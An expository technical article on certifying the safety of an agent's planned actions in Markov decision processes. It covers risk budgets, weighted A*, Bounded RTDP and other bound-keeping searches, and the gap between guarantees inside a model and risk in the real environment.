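# Certifying the safety of planned actions when the model may be wrong

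## What it means to certify a plan before acting

A planning agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that operates other software, chooses its actions by predicting where they would lead. Its model describes the possible states of the world, the actions it can take and the probability of each outcome, and the agent searches this model for a good plan. Some search algorithms return guaranteed upper and lower bounds along with the plan, usually on its cost. Engineers can sometimes turn these bounds into a safety check that runs before the agent moves, so that it acts only if the probability of a catastrophe is low enough. A certificate is a computed result showing that a safety requirement holds under stated assumptions.

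The methods come from AI planning, control engineering and probabilistic model checking, which automatically verifies systems that behave partly at random. AI safety researchers have since taken an interest. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes equipping AI systems with a world model, a mathematical specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper credits some existing algorithms with guarantees of this sort, including a 2005 planner by McMahan and colleagues that keeps an upper and a lower bound on cost as it searches. Most of the difficulty is that these guarantees hold only relative to the world model, which may be wrong.

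### States, policies and risk

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a cost $c(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot on a grid. The action "move east" normally moves the robot one cell east, but with some probability a navigation component fails and the robot ends up to the north instead.

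Ghallab, Nau and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Representation and Acting*, suggest getting those probabilities from statistics of past observations, but the observations may be few or may have been made on a drier day. The true environment is the system in which the agent acts, and model error is the difference between the environment's transitions and the model's.

A certificate has to apply to what the agent will actually execute, which may be a policy or an action sequence. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state or history, while an action sequence is a fixed list of actions that the agent carries out without reacting to what happens. The two are equivalent when every action has one certain outcome, but they can differ when actions can misfire. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) simulates a warehouse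 where a robot's move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise slips to one side. Twenty moves in a row all succeed with probability $0.9^{20}$, about 12%, so a robot following a fixed list of twenty moves will usually leave its planned path. The paper's planner works backwards from the goal and assigns an action to every cell, so a robot that has slipped takes the action for the cell where it now stands.

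An unsafe state is one that counts as catastrophic and that the agent must not enter. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a policy as the probability that it ever enters such a state. With $F$ for the set of unsafe states and $H$ for the horizon, the number of steps over which risk counts, the risk of policy $\pi$ from starting state $s_0$ is

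$$\rho^{\pi}(s_0) = \Pr\big(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le H \mid s_0, \pi\big).$$

The horizon may be unlimited, as it is in Geibel and Wysotzki's definition of risk as the probability of entering an error state. Much other work uses "risk" for the variance of the return, and the two measures can disagree badly. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible fails very reliably, but its variance is no higher than that of a policy that heads for the goal as fast as possible.

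Take a robot that has to walk along a ledge of 20 steps. The model gives a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, provided that the robot has not fallen already. It survives the whole walk with probability $0.999^{20}$, so its risk is

$$1 - 0.999^{20} \approx 0.0198,$$

or about 2.0%. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for large problems with limits on risk, analyses a history of states in much the same way: at each step the action either fails, with that step's own probability, or leads on to the next state in the history.

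The operator of the robot sets a risk budget, the highest risk at which a plan may go ahead. Here the budget is 5%, and the walk passes. The aim is seldom to minimise risk, since a robot can reduce its risk to zero by never leaving its charging station. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (2020) accordingly states the planning problem as maximising payoff subject to $\mathrm{Risk}(\pi) \le \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the budget.

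A risk budget must specify the period it covers. At the same risk of 0.001 per step, a ledge of 51 steps just stays within 5%, a ledge of 52 steps exceeds it, and a robot that walks ledges forever will fall with probability 1. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) caps the risk up to time $T$ at $\rho_0 + \delta T$, where $\rho_0$ is a fixed allowance and $\delta$ is an allowance per step. The ledge budget sets $\rho_0 = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0$, while a robot in continuous service would need the per-step term. Planners can also split one budget among many constraints. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) gives each constraint its own risk bound and requires that the bounds add up to no more than the total. Splitting 5% evenly over the 20-step ledge allows a risk of 0.25% per step, two and a half times what the model predicts.

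### Search and its guarantee about cost

A* is a simple search algorithm with a guarantee. It finds low-cost paths in a graph where every action has one certain outcome. A* scores each node $n$ that it has reached but not yet explored by adding two numbers. The first, $g(n)$, is what the cheapest route discovered up to now costs from the start to $n$. The second, $h(n)$, is a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining cost. A* then explores the node with the smallest total, $f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$. A heuristic is admissible if it never overestimates the remaining cost. For example, on a grid where a robot can step to any of eight neighbouring cells at a cost of 1, the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal is admissible, because no step can reduce either distance by more than 1 and obstacles can only add to the cost. If the heuristic is admissible, the path A* has found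 to the first goal it selects for exploration has the lowest possible cost.

That can take too long. Weighted A* multiplies the heuristic by a number $w > 1$ and explores nodes in order of $g(n) + w\,h(n)$, which pulls the search towards the goal. The path it finds may not be the cheapest, but as Hansen and Zhou (2011), in *Anytime Heuristic Search*, recount, its cost is at most $w$ times the optimum. The reason is short. Write $C^{\star}$ for the cost of a cheapest path. Until the search ends, some unexplored node $n$ lies on a cheapest path with its $g(n)$ already correct, and for that node

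$$g(n) + w\,h(n) \;\le\; w\,\big(g(n) + h(n)\big) \;\le\; w\,C^{\star}.$$

The algorithm selects the entry with the smallest value on its list. A goal's heuristic is zero, so its value is the cost of the path to it, and when the algorithm selects a goal, that cost cannot exceed $w\,C^{\star}$ either.

Hansen and Zhou observed that the search can continue after it finds a first path, and that doing so turns up better ones. The smallest unweighted $f$ among the unexplored nodes is a lower bound on the optimal cost. Dividing the best path's cost by this bound gives a suboptimality factor that the planner can report at any moment. This makes the method an anytime algorithm, meaning that a user can stop it at any point after the first path is found and have a usable answer, which improves with more time.

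Likhachev, Gordon and Thrun, in *ARA*, get a similar effect by running weighted A* repeatedly with a shrinking weight and reusing earlier work. On a small grid, their three searches, with weights of 2.5, 1.5 and 1, explored 23 cells in total, against 20 for a single optimal search. For a simulated robot arm with six joints and more than 3 billion states, their planner found a path within a factor of 3 of the optimum in about 0.05 seconds, while an optimal search ran out of memory. For an arm with twenty joints, the guaranteed factor was still 14.9 after 90 seconds. These factors are upper bounds on how much worse the returned path can be than the best one. According to *Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A\*'s Suboptimality* (2019), researchers widely believe that the weight greatly overstates the actual gap, though few data have been published on this.

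This guarantee covers only the cost of a path. Suppose the robot could avoid the ledge by taking an inland path of 45 steps with no drop beside it, and every step costs 1. The ledge path costs 20. Weighted A* with $w = 1.5$ can return only paths that cost 30 or less, so it must return the ledge path. With $w = 3$, it could return either. Lowering $w$ from 3 to 1.5 therefore rules out the safe path. If the model's chance of a fall were 0.1 per step along the ledge, the risk of falling would be 88%, but the certified factor would be the same because $f$ doesn't include the chance of a fall.

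Adding a penalty for falling to the plan's expected cost does not guarantee that the plan chosen stays within the permitted risk. Arief and colleagues use a penalty of 80 for a collision in their warehouse. With the same penalty on the ledge and a 30% risk of falling, the expected cost of the ledge walk is at most $20 + 0.3 \times 80 = 44$. This is still below 45, so the plan with the lowest expected cost would carry six times the permitted risk. A larger penalty would move the threshold, but Geibel and Wysotzki object to the approach itself, since the optimiser returns a policy whose probability of failure nobody has computed. They also find it inappropriate to subtract a penalty for an explosion from a chemical plant's yield when the explosion could kill people. Both objections seem right for certification, where the operator needs the probability itself.

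### Estimates, bounds in the model and bounds in the true environment

An engineer may make three claims about the ledge that sound alike. She may estimate that the risk is about 2%, prove that the risk in the model is at most 2%, or prove that the risk on the actual ledge is at most 2%.

An estimate can be higher or lower than the true value. If the true model risk is 1.98% and the engineer simulates 100 walks in the model, she will see no falls in about 13.5% of such batches. A careless engineer would then report a risk of zero, but no falls in 100 walks only supports an upper bound of about 3% with 95% confidence. Brázdil and colleagues stress that guarantees from sampling still carry a small chance of a significant error.

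A sound bound is never on the wrong side of the true value, provided its stated assumptions hold. Avoiding sampling does not automatically make a bound sound. Until roughly a decade before Brázdil and colleagues wrote, popular model checkers computed the highest probability of reaching a set of states by approaching it from below, and they stopped without a sound criterion. The result could be far too low, so when those states were unsafe, the checkers could greatly understate the risk.

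Meeting a collision budget in experiments is also different from certifying a plan. One variant of Arief and colleagues' planner estimates collision probabilities from experience and adjusts its caution after every trip. In their simulations, it kept the collision rate within budgets spanning two orders of magnitude. But the constraint holds on average over time, and an individual policy along the way may exceed the budget, so the method does not certify the next trip.

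Dalrymple and colleagues use the word "guarantee" for formal proofs, for sound upper bounds on the probability of a violation, and for estimates of an upper bound that converge as computation grows. A reader therefore can't tell from the word alone which claim is being made.

Applying a conclusion about the model to the actual ledge requires a further premise that connects the two. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) states that any mathematical proof is a proof inside a model only. It describes two ways to narrow the gap between the model and reality. One is to make the model more accurate, which for the ledge means measuring how often robots slip on that rock. The other is to change reality to fit the model better, by adding a handrail or a safety margin.

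A third approach is to make the model deliberately too permissive. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) notes that verification engineers typically use environment models that include more behaviours than are possible, so that a proof covers the real ones too. According to the same paper, this may not always work, because for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list all the variables that matter.

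Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such doubts that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair defence against someone who prefers testing alone. In their example, a million safe miles in a test car stop being good evidence if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. But making assumptions explicit does not make a model correct, and it helps only if somebody can check them.

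### Unfinished search and a wrong model

Two things can therefore separate the number on a certificate from the risk the robot runs. The search may be unfinished, or the model may be wrong. Let $u$ be the upper bound on risk when the search stops, $\rho_M$ the risk of the plan in the model and $\rho_E$ its risk in the true environment. Then

$$\rho_E = u - (u - \rho_M) + (\rho_E - \rho_M).$$

The term $u - \rho_M$ comes from unfinished search. If $u$ is sound, this term is never negative and is no larger than the search gap, which is the difference between the upper and lower bounds when search stops. Suppose the planner has so far placed the risk of the ledge between 1% and 9%. The operator cannot approve the walk under a 5% budget, although its risk in the model is 2%. More computation might narrow the range to between 1.5% and 4%, which would allow her to approve it. Stopping early makes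 her reject a usable plan, but it never makes her approve one that exceeds the budget, as long as the model is right.

The term $\rho_E - \rho_M$ comes from model error and can have either sign. The planner cannot compute it from the model, and further search does not reduce it. For example, the bounds could meet at exactly 1.98% even if the ledge has iced over since it was last measured.

Longer search may even make matters worse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in learned models, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. In its example, a robot is near an obstacle hidden from view. If the robot's internal state no longer includes the obstacle, the model may predict a clear path, and the planner may choose that path because it looks clear. A planner that compares thousands of plans and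 keeps the one with the lowest predicted risk has thousands of chances to pick a plan whose risk the model underestimates.

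## How heuristic search produces upper and lower bounds

When actions have uncertain outcomes, the planner needs a policy, whose cost is an average over everything that might happen. *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming* (McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon, 2005) shows how a search can find upper and lower bounds on this average while examining only part of the model.

The setting is a stochastic shortest path problem, which is a Markov decision process with a start state $s_0$ and a goal state that the agent never leaves and where it incurs no cost. A policy is proper if it reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. A value function assigns a number to each state, and the optimal value function $v^\star$ gives the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from each state.

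### The Bellman backup

Given any value function $v$, the planner can score an action by adding its immediate cost to the average value of the states it may lead to:

$$Q_v(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s').$$

A Bellman backup replaces $v(s)$ with the smallest action score in $s$, $\min_a Q_v(s,a)$. The greedy policy for $v$ takes the action with the smallest score in every state. Only the optimal value function stays the same when the planner backs up every state.

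McMahan and colleagues give an example with one state besides the goal. Action $a$ costs 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action $b$ costs 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1; otherwise it leaves the agent in place. The best policy is to repeat $b$, which takes ten attempts on average, so the true value is 100.

If $v$ is a lower bound on the true value in every state, the scores are lower bounds too, and so is the backed-up value. The same holds for upper bounds. A planner can therefore start with crude bounds and tighten them with backups in any order, and neither bound will cross the true value.

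### One trial of Bounded RTDP

Real-time dynamic programming (RTDP), an older algorithm, simulates runs, called trials, from the start state $s_0$ and updates the values of the states they pass through. It keeps one value function, usually a lower bound. Bounded RTDP also runs trials from $s_0$, but it keeps both a lower bound $v_\ell$ and an upper bound $v_u$, which are zero at the goal.

1. Back up both bounds at the current state $s$, and choose the action $a$ with the smallest score under the lower bound.
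2. Give each possible next state $s'$ the weight $b(s') = P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(v_u(s') - v_\ell(s')\big)$, and add the weights to get $B$.
3. End the trial if $B$ is smaller than $\big(v_u(s_0) - v_\ell(s_0)\big)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is a constant that the experiments set between 10 and 100.
4. Otherwise, draw the next state with probability $b(s')/B$ and return to step 1.
5. After the trial ends, go back through the visited states in reverse order and back up both bounds at each.

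The search runs trials until the gap at the start state, $v_u(s_0) - v_\ell(s_0)$, is no larger than a chosen tolerance $\alpha$.

The weights direct the search to states that are likely and whose bounds are far apart. Suppose an action leads with probability 0.99 to a state with bounds of 20 and 21, and with probability 0.01 to a state with bounds of 20 and 1,020. The weights are 0.99 and 10, so the trial goes to the unlikely state about 91% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary simulation. The goal has no gap, so its weight is zero and a trial never enters it. The quantity $B$ is the average gap one step ahead, and once it is small, continuing the trial would reveal little more.

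The reverse pass saves work because any tightening of the last state's bounds carries over immediately to the state before it, and so on back to the start.

### Which policy the upper bound covers

The simulation follows the policy that is greedy for the lower bound, because low estimates draw the search towards options that might turn out to be good. When the user asks for a plan, however, Bounded RTDP returns the policy that is greedy for the upper bound. Only this policy comes with a guarantee, and only if the upper bound is monotone, which means that a backup would not raise it in any state:

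$$v_u(s) \;\ge\; \min_a Q_{v_u}(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

A monotone lower bound satisfies the reverse inequality, so a backup never reduces it.

The greedy policy $\pi$ for a monotone upper bound $v_u$ has an expected cost no greater than the bound. Hansen (2012) gives a short proof in *Suboptimality Bounds for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. Taking one step of $\pi$ and then incurring a final cost of $v_u$ has an expected total cost of $\min_a Q_{v_u}(s,a)$, which is at most $v_u(s)$. By the same inequality, replacing the final cost with another step of $\pi$ followed by a final cost of $v_u$ cannot increase the expected total. Repeating the replacement shows that the expected cost of $\pi$ is at most $v_u(s)$ however long it runs. If every step has a positive cost, $\pi$ must also reach the goal with probability 1, since a policy that might never reach it would have an infinite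 expected cost.

The two-action example shows that nothing similar holds for a lower bound. Its lower bound is 10, the cost of a single lucky attempt at $b$. With this value, the scores are

$$Q(a) = 1 + 10 = 11, \qquad Q(b) = 10 + 0.9 \times 10 = 19,$$

so the greedy policy picks $a$ and stays put forever. An upper bound of 150 gives

$$Q(a) = 1 + 150 = 151, \qquad Q(b) = 10 + 0.9 \times 150 = 145,$$

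and the greedy policy picks $b$. The bound is monotone, since 145 is below 150, and the policy's actual cost of 100 respects it.

More search would eventually correct the lower bound's policy, but slowly. Action $a$ scores better than $b$ as long as the lower bound is below 90, and each backup in that range raises it by only 1. Stopping after 50 backups would give correct bounds of 60 and about 100.3. The upper bound's policy would cost 100, but the lower bound's policy would never reach the goal. It takes 124 backups to bring the bounds within 0.1 of each other.

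An upper bound can also be correct without being monotone, and then its greedy policy may fail too. Suppose a robot can move between any two of three places, two rooms and a hall, at a cost of 1 per move, and can reach the goal only from the hall, at a cost of 10. The true values are then 11 in both rooms and 10 in the hall, so 50 for each room and 1,000 for the hall are correct upper bounds. But from either room, moving to the other room scores 51 and moving to the hall scores 1,001, so the greedy policy moves back and forth between the rooms forever. The bound isn't monotone because 50 is less than 51. A correct upper bound on the optimal cost therefore doesn't prove that the policy a planner returns meets that bound.

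### Where the first upper bound comes from

The planner can easily find a first lower bound by treating the problem as if the agent could choose the outcome of each action. This turns it into an ordinary shortest-path problem that A* can solve.

An initial upper bound takes more work to compute. The cost function of any proper policy is a monotone upper bound, but computing it exactly means solving a system of linear equations, one per state, which can take time proportional to the cube of the number of states. McMahan and colleagues avoid this with a sweep modelled on Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds shortest paths by working outwards from one point in order of distance.

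Their sweep starts at the goal and finishes one state at a time. At each stage, it picks the state and action with the highest probability of reaching the goal through states already finished, and breaks ties by expected cost. It imagines a run that follows these actions and stops as soon as it leaves the finished part of the order. For each state $s$, it records the probability $p_g(s)$ that the run ends at the goal and the expected cost $w(s)$ up to that point. The upper bound is then

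$$v_u(s) = w(s) + \big(1 - p_g(s)\big)\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is a price for runs that stop short of the goal. The planner computes how large $\lambda$ must be for the bound to be monotone in every state. In the two-action example, the run tries $b$ once, so $p_g = 0.1$ and $w = 10$. A second attempt would raise the chance of success from 0.1 to 0.19 and the expected cost from 10 to 19, which gives $\lambda = 9/0.09 = 100$. The bound is $10 + 0.9 \times 100 = 100$, which happens to be the exact answer. In larger problems the bound is usually looser, because one price has to cover every state.

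The sweep takes time proportional to $n \log n$ for $n$ states, provided each action has only a few outcomes. It has to visit every state. Without further information, no method can avoid this in general, because any skipped state could have an arbitrarily high cost.

The extra information can be a fallback policy with a known upper bound on its cost. McMahan and colleagues suggest sitting still and waiting for help, with a cost high enough to cover the worst case of a system failure. The planner gives every state an imaginary action that leads straight to the goal and costs as much as the fallback's bound. This action represents switching to the fallback and staying with it. The bound need not be tight. Adding the action doesn't change the optimal cost, because the fallback was always available.

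When the agent acts on an unfinished search, it checks the upper bound at each state it reaches. If the bound is at least as large as the best score among the ordinary actions, the agent takes the greedy action. If the bound is smaller, its value must have come from the fallback, so the agent switches to the fallback permanently. The guarantee then covers the search and the fallback together, but it is only as reliable as the fallback's own bound. A robot in a corridor can probably wait for help with a known outcome, but an aircraft that has lost power can't.

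Hansen points out another source, the policy that picks actions uniformly at random. If any proper policy exists, the random policy will eventually match its actions by chance for long enough to reach the goal, so the random policy is proper too. In the two-action example, its cost is 110. In a large problem, it could take a very long time to reach the goal, and the planner would still have to compute its cost.

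### How Bounded RTDP performed

McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on four problems. Problems A and B use a racetrack with 21,559 states, where the agent steers a car by choosing its acceleration. In A, the chosen acceleration fails to take effect with probability 0.2. In B, a random acceleration occurs with probability 0.01. Problems C and D use a grid with about 6,800 states and 13 actions. In C, the agent aims at a wrong cell near the intended one with probability 0.2, and in D, it aims at a random nearby cell with probability 0.01. The errors in B and D are rarer but have more possible outcomes, so the agent could reach almost any state.

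The table gives values at the start state before any trials.

| Problem | Lower bound | Optimal cost | Upper bound from the sweep | Cost of the policy greedy for the lower bound | Cost of the policy greedy for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 23 | 63 | 29 | 32 |
| B | 19.0 | 19.9 | 26.9 | 13 billion | 20.1 |
| C | 52 | 176 | 1,642 | 15,283 | 485 |
| D | 63.0 | 116.7 | 182.1 | 7,662 | 117.1 |

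In problem B, the lower bound is within 5% of the optimal cost, yet its greedy policy has a cost of 13 billion. A lower bound's quality is therefore a poor guide to the quality of its policy. The upper bound's policy has a cost of 20.1 in the same problem and stays under its bound in all four problems. In problem A, the lower bound's policy is the better of the two, though nobody could have known this from the bounds.

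In the main comparison, each algorithm ran until it met its own stopping rule. Bounded RTDP stopped when the gap between its upper and lower bounds fell to 0.1. Labelled RTDP (LRTDP) and heuristic dynamic programming (HDP) keep only a lower bound and stop when backups change it by less than a set tolerance. No rule converts this tolerance into a bound on the policy's cost, so the researchers set it to 0.1 divided by the expected number of steps of an optimal policy, which a real user wouldn't know.

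On problem D, Bounded RTDP was 6.4 times as fast as HDP when both started from the informed bounds, and 3.2 times as fast when both started from crude ones. On B and D, the competing algorithms visited every state before they stopped, because almost every state was reachable with some tiny probability. Bounded RTDP visited 28% of the states in problem B and narrowed the gap between the bounds to 0.1 in 10% of them. These percentages make Bounded RTDP look somewhat more efficient than it is, because they leave out the initial sweep, which visits every state. The timings also exclude this sweep.

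The researchers also ran Bounded RTDP and plain RTDP 100 times each, interrupting them at intervals to compare the value functions each had reached. Bounded RTDP often did better for the same number of backups and never did much worse. But in this test the agent ran RTDP on whatever value function it received and kept improving that function on the way to the goal. The agent did not use the guaranteed policy, so the test measures how useful the value functions are to an agent of this kind.

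### Growing a graph between two bounds

*Iterative Bounding LAO* (Warnquist, Kvarnström and Doherty, 2010) combines two bounds with LAO*, a relative of A* that can handle uncertain outcomes and loops. LAO* builds a graph of states from the start state instead of simulating long runs. It finds the best partial policy within that graph, then explores the states on the graph's boundary that this policy might reach.

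The new version uses its lower bound to guide the search and its upper bound to decide which branches to skip. A state counts as solved when its relative gap, the difference between its bounds divided by the lower bound, is below the current tolerance. The algorithm halves this tolerance each time the start state meets it. It also estimates how likely the policy is to reach each edge state, multiplies this by the state's relative gap, and explores only the edge states that score above average. This is similar to the sampling in Bounded RTDP, but it selects states by a rule instead of at random.

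The returned policy is again greedy for the upper bound, and its guarantee requires the initial upper bound to be monotone (the paper's term is "uniformly improvable"). The racetrack experiments used a constant bound of 1,000, which isn't monotone by itself, so the researchers added a "plan more" action that costs 1,000 and takes the car directly to the goal. This is formally the same as the fallback construction, except that the action doesn't represent a real policy. The bound applies to the actual track only once the returned policy no longer uses "plan more" in any state it can reach.

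The other test, in which a technician must repair a printer with an unknown fault, has a real fallback. The planner has only the probability of each fault. In the fallback routine, the technician goes through the components in a fixed order, inspects each one that can be inspected and repairs it if it is faulty, and repairs the rest without inspection. This routine always fixes the printer, and a formula gives its expected cost without any search. For the lower bound, the planner computes the cost as if the technician could see the fault.

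The paper compares the algorithm with Bounded RTDP at several tolerances. On the printer, at a tolerance of 0.1%, a version of the algorithm that also weights its lower bound, much as weighted A* does, explored 945 states in 80 seconds, while Bounded RTDP explored 3,222 in 164 seconds. On one of the racetracks, the weighted version again explored fewer states, 4,353 against 6,800, but took longer, 1.39 seconds against 0.33. Each new printer state requires a slow probability calculation, while a new racetrack state takes little time to explore, so the better choice depends on how long it takes to explore a state.

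The certified gap can also be much larger than the true one. On the same racetrack, the loosest tolerance allowed the upper bound to be twice the lower bound, and the weighted version returned a policy with a cost of 34.70, about 49% above the optimum of roughly 23.25. At a tolerance of 10%, the policy's cost was 23.95, about 3% above the optimum.

### Guarantees from a lower bound alone

Keeping two bounds roughly doubles the work of each backup, and finding the initial monotone upper bound can take a lot of computation. In *Efficient Bounds in Heuristic Search Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansen and Abdoulahi (2015) therefore looked for a guarantee that needs only a lower bound.

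The search usually stops when a full round of backups changes no value by more than a small tolerance. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) observes that the resulting value functions yield an optimal policy in practice if the tolerance is small enough. Hansen and Abdoulahi agree that the test often works well, but it doesn't show how small the tolerance must be. Suppose that action $a$ in the two-action example costs 0.001 instead of 1, and that the tolerance is 0.01. The first backup raises the lower bound from 10 to 10.001, so the test stops the search, and the greedy policy loops forever.

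Hansen and Abdoulahi compare the change with the cost of an action instead. Let $v_{k-1}$ be the lower bound before a round of backups and $v_k$ the lower bound after it. The residual $r$ is the largest increase in any state, and $c_{\min}$ is the smallest cost of any action. If $r < c_{\min}$, then the greedy policy for $v_{k-1}$ is proper, and its expected cost from state $s$ is at most

$$\frac{\big(v_k(s) - r\big)\, c_{\min}}{c_{\min} - r}.$$

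An agent following the policy must reach the goal. At each step, the cost of its action plus the average lower bound at the next state equals $v_k(s)$, which is at most $v_{k-1}(s) + r$. The action costs at least $c_{\min}$, so the lower bound falls by at least $c_{\min} - r$ per step on average. The bound starts out finite and never goes below zero, so it can't keep falling at this rate forever.

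In the original two-action example, the residual is 1 while the greedy policy picks $a$. This equals the smallest action cost, so the policy correctly fails the test. Once the lower bound reaches 95, the policy picks $b$, the residual is 0.5, and the formula gives an upper bound of 190. This bound is correct but nearly twice the true cost, because the formula allows for steps that cost as little as 1, while $b$ costs 10. Hansen and Abdoulahi note that the smallest cost among the actions the policy uses can replace $c_{\min}$. Here that cost is 10, and the formula then gives exactly 100.

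The test was added to LAO* and tried on four benchmark problems. On a racetrack with 21,371 states, the search could first prove that its policy reaches the goal after 42 rounds, when the residual was 0.0036 and the bound almost equalled the policy's true cost. On a double-pendulum swing-up problem, the first proof came after 16 rounds, when the residual was 0.41, the policy's true cost was 54.1 and the bound was 64.9. On an elevator-control problem, the search proved that a policy reaches the goal after 217 rounds, then switched to policies that failed the test for several rounds before it found another that passed. A planner that uses this test should therefore keep the last policy that passed. Every action cost 1 in all four problems, which is the most favourable case for the formula.

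*General Error Bounds in Heuristic Search Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Hansen and Abdoulahi, 2016) later extended the method to any cost structure. Hansen's earlier paper covers the opposite case, where the planner has a monotone upper bound $v_u$ and needs to bound its distance from the optimum. When all costs are positive, the error is at most the residual multiplied by a limit on the expected number of steps. This limit follows from $v_u$, since a policy that costs at most 100 can't take more than 100 steps on average if each step costs at least 1.

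This product can be very loose. Hansen ran policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates a policy and then switches to the one that is greedy for its values, on an 11-cell grid where the agent earns 1 or −1 at the end and loses 0.04 per step. After two switches the error bound was still 16.9, although every cell's value was within about 0.02 of its final value. A third switch reduced the bound to 0.3. Arief and colleagues report the same weakness in their navigation tests, where Hansen's bound was vacuous at realistic rates of slipping even though the policy they were checking had no gap.

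In *Occupation-Weighted Performance Bounds for Rollout Policies in Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Hansson and Wahlberg (2026) consider value functions that may be too high in some states and too low in others, as a learned one might be. If every step costs 1 and the value function is off by less than one half everywhere, its greedy policy reaches the goal with probability 1. They show that the threshold can't be any higher. In their counterexample, the true values of two states are 2 and 1, and the approximation assigns 1.5 to both. Moving on and staying put then have the same estimated cost, so the agent may stay forever. The guarantee requires a proof that the error is below one half, and one source they suggest for that proof is a pair of verified upper and lower bounds.

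All of these methods assume that at least one policy is proper, meaning that it reaches the goal with probability 1. In Warnquist and colleagues' racetrack, a car that hits a wall goes back to the start, so a crash only delays it. But a robot that falls off a ledge can't try again. If every route carries some chance of a fall, no policy is proper, and the guarantees above don't apply. The modeller can fix this by having a fall end the task with a fixed penalty, but the methods then bound the expected cost, not the probability of a fall.

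## From planning bounds to the probability of reaching an unsafe state

A fixed penalty for a fall turns a risky task into a problem about cost, but a bound on that cost also limits the risk. Suppose that no cost is negative, that entering an unsafe state costs at least $K$, and that the policy $\pi$ the agent will follow has an expected cost of at most $U$. Runs that enter an unsafe state add at least $K$ times their probability to the expected cost, and the other runs cannot bring it down. Therefore

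$$K\,\rho^{\pi}(s_0) \le U, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho^{\pi}(s_0) \le \frac{U}{K}.$$

With $U = 20$ and $K = 1{,}000$, the risk is at most 2%. This bound partly answers Geibel and Wysotzki's objection that a penalty does not give the probability of failure.

The limit is often loose because $U$ also includes the cost of ordinary steps. Suppose each step on the 20-step ledge costs 1, and a fall costs 1,000 and ends the task. Steps and falls then each add 19.8 to the expected cost, so $U$ is about 39.6 and the limit is 3.96%, twice the actual risk. If the engineer has a lower bound $L$ on the expected cost of the steps alone, she can use $(U - L)/K$ instead. She could also raise the penalty to $K = 100{,}000$, which lowers the limit to 2.0%, but the penalty also affects which plan the search selects. Above a penalty of about 1,270, the 45-step inland path has a lower expected cost than the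 ledge, so the planner avoids a risk that the operator was willing to accept. To prevent this, the engineer can choose the plan with one penalty and then compute its cost with another.

The argument fails when costs can be negative. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 100 with probability 0.9 and causes a catastrophe costing 1,000 with probability 0.1. Its expected cost is $100 - 90 = 10$, so $U/K$ would give 1%, a tenth of the true risk. If no run can earn more than $R$ in total, the engineer can add $R$ to the cost of every run, which gives a valid limit of $(U + R)/K$, or 11% here.

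Discounting can also give a policy a low total penalty when its risk of reaching an unsafe state is high. Some planners multiply a penalty incurred after $t$ steps by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a fall after 20 steps counts for only 36% of its full penalty.

### Bounding the risk directly

The engineer can avoid these complications by making ordinary steps free and setting $K = 1$. The expected cost of a policy is then exactly its risk. Write $r^{\pi}(s)$ for the risk from state $s$ over an unlimited horizon. It is 1 in every unsafe state, and in every other state it is the average risk of the possible next states:

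$$r^{\pi}(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\, r^{\pi}(s').$$

Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, the planner can use those values as initial bounds for every state without computing anything. In a cost problem, it needs a sweep or a fallback policy to get the initial upper bound.

Suppose the search has followed a policy through part of the model. It finds that 0.5% of the probability ends in unsafe states and 96% in safe final states. The other 3.5% arrives at states that the search has not expanded. Perhaps none of that 3.5% leads to a catastrophe, or perhaps all of it does, so the risk lies between 0.5% and 4%. A better bound on the unexpanded states narrows the range. Let $p_F$ be the probability that the search has traced to unsafe states, $p_x$ the probability of arriving at the unexpanded state $x$, and $u(x)$ an upper bound on the risk from there. Then

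$$p_F \;\le\; \rho^{\pi}(s_0) \;\le\; p_F + \sum_x p_x\, u(x).$$

If $u(x)$ is 0.2 at every unexpanded state, the upper limit falls to $0.005 + 0.035 \times 0.2 = 0.012$, or 1.2%. The plan now passes under a budget of 2%. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) uses the same calculation but sets the boundary at $k$ steps, so the 3.5% would be the probability that a run is still undecided at that point.

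The bound of 0.2 must hold for whatever the agent does in those states. It could come from a fallback policy, or from analyzing the worst policy available there. If it only describes the best possible continuation, the agent may have no plan that achieves it.

### A bound for the best policy

The same problem arises at the start state. The chosen policy's risk lies between the lowest and highest risk of any policy, so an upper bound on the highest risk also applies to every policy, including the chosen one. In *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes*, Szekeres, Marussy and Majzik (2024) compute such a bound on the worst-case probability of reaching an error state. The choices in the decision process can represent unknown factors that nobody controls.

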